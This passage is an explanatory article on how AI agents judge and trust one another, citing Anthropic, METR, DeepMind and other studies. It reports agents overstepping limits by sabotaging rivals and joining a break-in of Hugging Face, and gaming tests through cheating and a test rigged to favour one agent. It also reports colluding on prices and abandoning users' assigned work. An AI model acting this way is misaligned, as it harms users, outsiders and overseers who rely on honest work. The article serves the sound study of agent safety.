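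Anthropic argues that making agents more or less sceptical would fix one problem and worsen the other. An agent that dismissed any report the others contradicted would do well against the lying scout but badly in the hiring decision. Scoring each source on its past accuracy, as Teacy and colleagues' TRAVOS does, would help with the scouts, who report repeatedly, but not with a group that meets only once. In such a group, the others could ask the dissenter for its evidence and check it, which takes time but doesn't require a record of past accuracy.

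Agreement among agents is also weaker evidence than it looks if they run on the same model. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their code the same name without consulting one another. If a reviewer misses one error in five, two reviewers whose mistakes are independent would both miss an error 4% of the time, but two copies of the same model that overlook the same errors could both miss it 20% of the time. A team that wants a second opinion should get it from a different model.

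Some agents avoided the problem by not depending on one another. When Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents write a computer game, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files widely and still got most changes accepted. Judged by acceptance rate alone, the Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents would have seemed to work together well.

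### Suspicion, truces and price-fixing

An agent also has to judge what its peers intend. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, although each was only following instructions. They locked one another out of accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed their rivals' processes, and disguised malicious code as someone else's.

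Across 120 four-hour trials, the conflict ended in a truce in 98% of those with Mythos 5, while in most of those with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 it ended by force or not at all. In many of the truces, agents explained the conflicting instructions, apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. The agents could have avoided most of the damage by asking what the others were doing before retaliating.

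A truce did not always serve the users. In several trials, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test how well the program ran in each language and keep the version that performed best. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The other two honoured the agreement and accepted the result, which meant abandoning the work their users had assigned them.

Cooperation between agents can harm outsiders too. Anthropic had between three and eight agents compete to sell the same goods, each told to maximise its own profit. When they could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any way to talk, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public price list. Sellers who match prices this way hardly need to trust each other, because each can see at once if another undercuts it. An operator may want agents to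 rely on one another within a team but not when they compete, and making them more trusting in general would not achieve both.

### Acting on what peers say

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to take a cybersecurity test separately found a way to exchange messages on a message board, and some broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research found in about 1,300 transcripts. More than 50 agents posted within a few hours of the first message. About 1,200 used the board to help one another cheat on the test, and 700 joined the break-in.

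The agents used methods that others had posted and treated others' conduct as a reason to continue. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* quotes one agent that gave "peers doing it" as its justification for continuing. *AI agents are learning to work together* (i24NEWS, 2026) reports that another agent doubted whether an experiment was worth ending its own run for, but carried it out after repeated encouragement from the group.

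Neither case is clear evidence of trust. Anderson notes that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for a way to cheat. Their peers' example may therefore have served more to justify cheating than to prompt it. The agents also tested at least some of the shared methods before relying on them. In an analysis reported by i24NEWS, the sociologist Or Rubin suggests that the agent that gave up its run may have been too agreeable, imitated self-sacrifice in human writing, or learned in training to put a group's goal first. OpenAI favours an explanation of the last kind, believing that training agents to work under a coordinating agent taught them to defer to other agents.

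Distrust did not stop misconduct in another large group. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematics problems. Some began to cheat, and the cheating spread suddenly. Other agents tried to counter it but had no tools to stop it. In Han and colleagues' simulations, a player who catches a defector can stop cooperating with it, whereas the DeepMind agents had to keep sharing a system with the cheats they had recognised.

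Peers can also draw information out of an agent. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) simulated a month on a social network with thousands of agents and found that the agents violated privacy more in extended social exchanges than when answering a single message. In a preliminary result from the AI Alignment Foundation, agents disclosed a secret more often when peers made their help conditional.

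### What credentials can establish

After an agent on the OpenAI agents' board accidentally posted under another's name, the agents began signing their messages. MINT's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that 19 agents published the keys needed to check their signatures and sent 429 signed messages that day. METR found that one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature, so a forged signature could have fooled it.

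A valid signature shows that a message came from whoever holds the key, which prevents impersonation, a practical danger. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Sap and colleagues had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to make agents with email accounts and long-term memory fail. The failures included accepting a false identity and obeying people other than the agent's owner. The paper notes that in February 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, made identity and authorization priorities of its agent standards initiative.

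Current protocols, the shared technical rules that let agents from different companies work together, mostly deal with authentication and authorisation. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, an agent publishes a card that lists the skills its operator says it has and how others should authenticate themselves to it. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a customer signs a mandate stating what an agent may buy, so a shop can confirm that the customer authorised the purchase. Neither the card nor the mandate is evidence that the agent has the listed skills or will buy sensibly.

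| What an agent presents | What it can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Signed message | Which key holder sent it | Whether the message is true |
| Signed mandate | What a customer allowed | Whether the agent understood what the customer wanted |
| Log of actions | What the agent did | Why it did it |
| Shared ratings | How past partners judged it | How it will act when the stakes or its instructions change |

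*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes supporting trade between agents with credentials that others can verify, including evidence of past work. Like the signed references in Huynh and colleagues' model, these would give a new customer some evidence about an agent, but they could still come from the agent's friends.

Ratings also predict less about an agent than about a person, because an operator can replace the model behind an agent overnight and keep the agent's name. Suppose an agent has 98 successes and two failures, which gives 0.97 under the beta formula. If its operator then installs a new model, most of that evidence is about a system that no longer exists. A cautious customer might count each old outcome as a tenth of one, which lowers the estimate to 0.90 and lets new outcomes change it quickly. The customer can do this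 only if they know about the replacement, so an agent's credentials should include its model version and a record of major changes to its instructions.

An operator can also run thousands of copies of an agent under one name or start again under another. A bad rating deters misconduct only if it hurts whoever controls the agent. Anthropic observes that agents enter a market with "no reputation to lose", but the companies that run them have reputations, and money that a court can take. Linking an agent's identity to a legally responsible operator would therefore deter misconduct more than giving the agent its own rating. On eBay, the dealer's name earned him 8.1% more, and he would have lost that premium himself if he had cheated.

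### Limiting what a partner can do

People and agents that cannot predict what another agent will do can still limit the damage it can cause. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero propose that an agent delegating part of a job should grant only the permissions that part requires. An AI travel agent that hires another agent to find a hotel might let it see the dates and spend up to $300, but not read the customer's email. With these limits, the second agent doesn't have to be as reliable, because a failure does less harm.

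They also propose dividing a job until someone can verify each part, and delegating only then. This suits a program that has to pass a set of tests, or a hotel booking that has to match certain dates. It is harder to apply to negotiation. A customer can verify that an agent sold the bicycle for at least $30, but not whether a better agent would have got $65. An operator could estimate that shortfall by running several agents on similar sales, as Anthropic did, but an individual customer usually can't. ARIA, a British research funding agency, is supporting work on such problems. Its *Scaling Trust programme thesis* describes plans for an arena to test agents that find partners, negotiate and enforce agreements, and for new tools and fundamental research.
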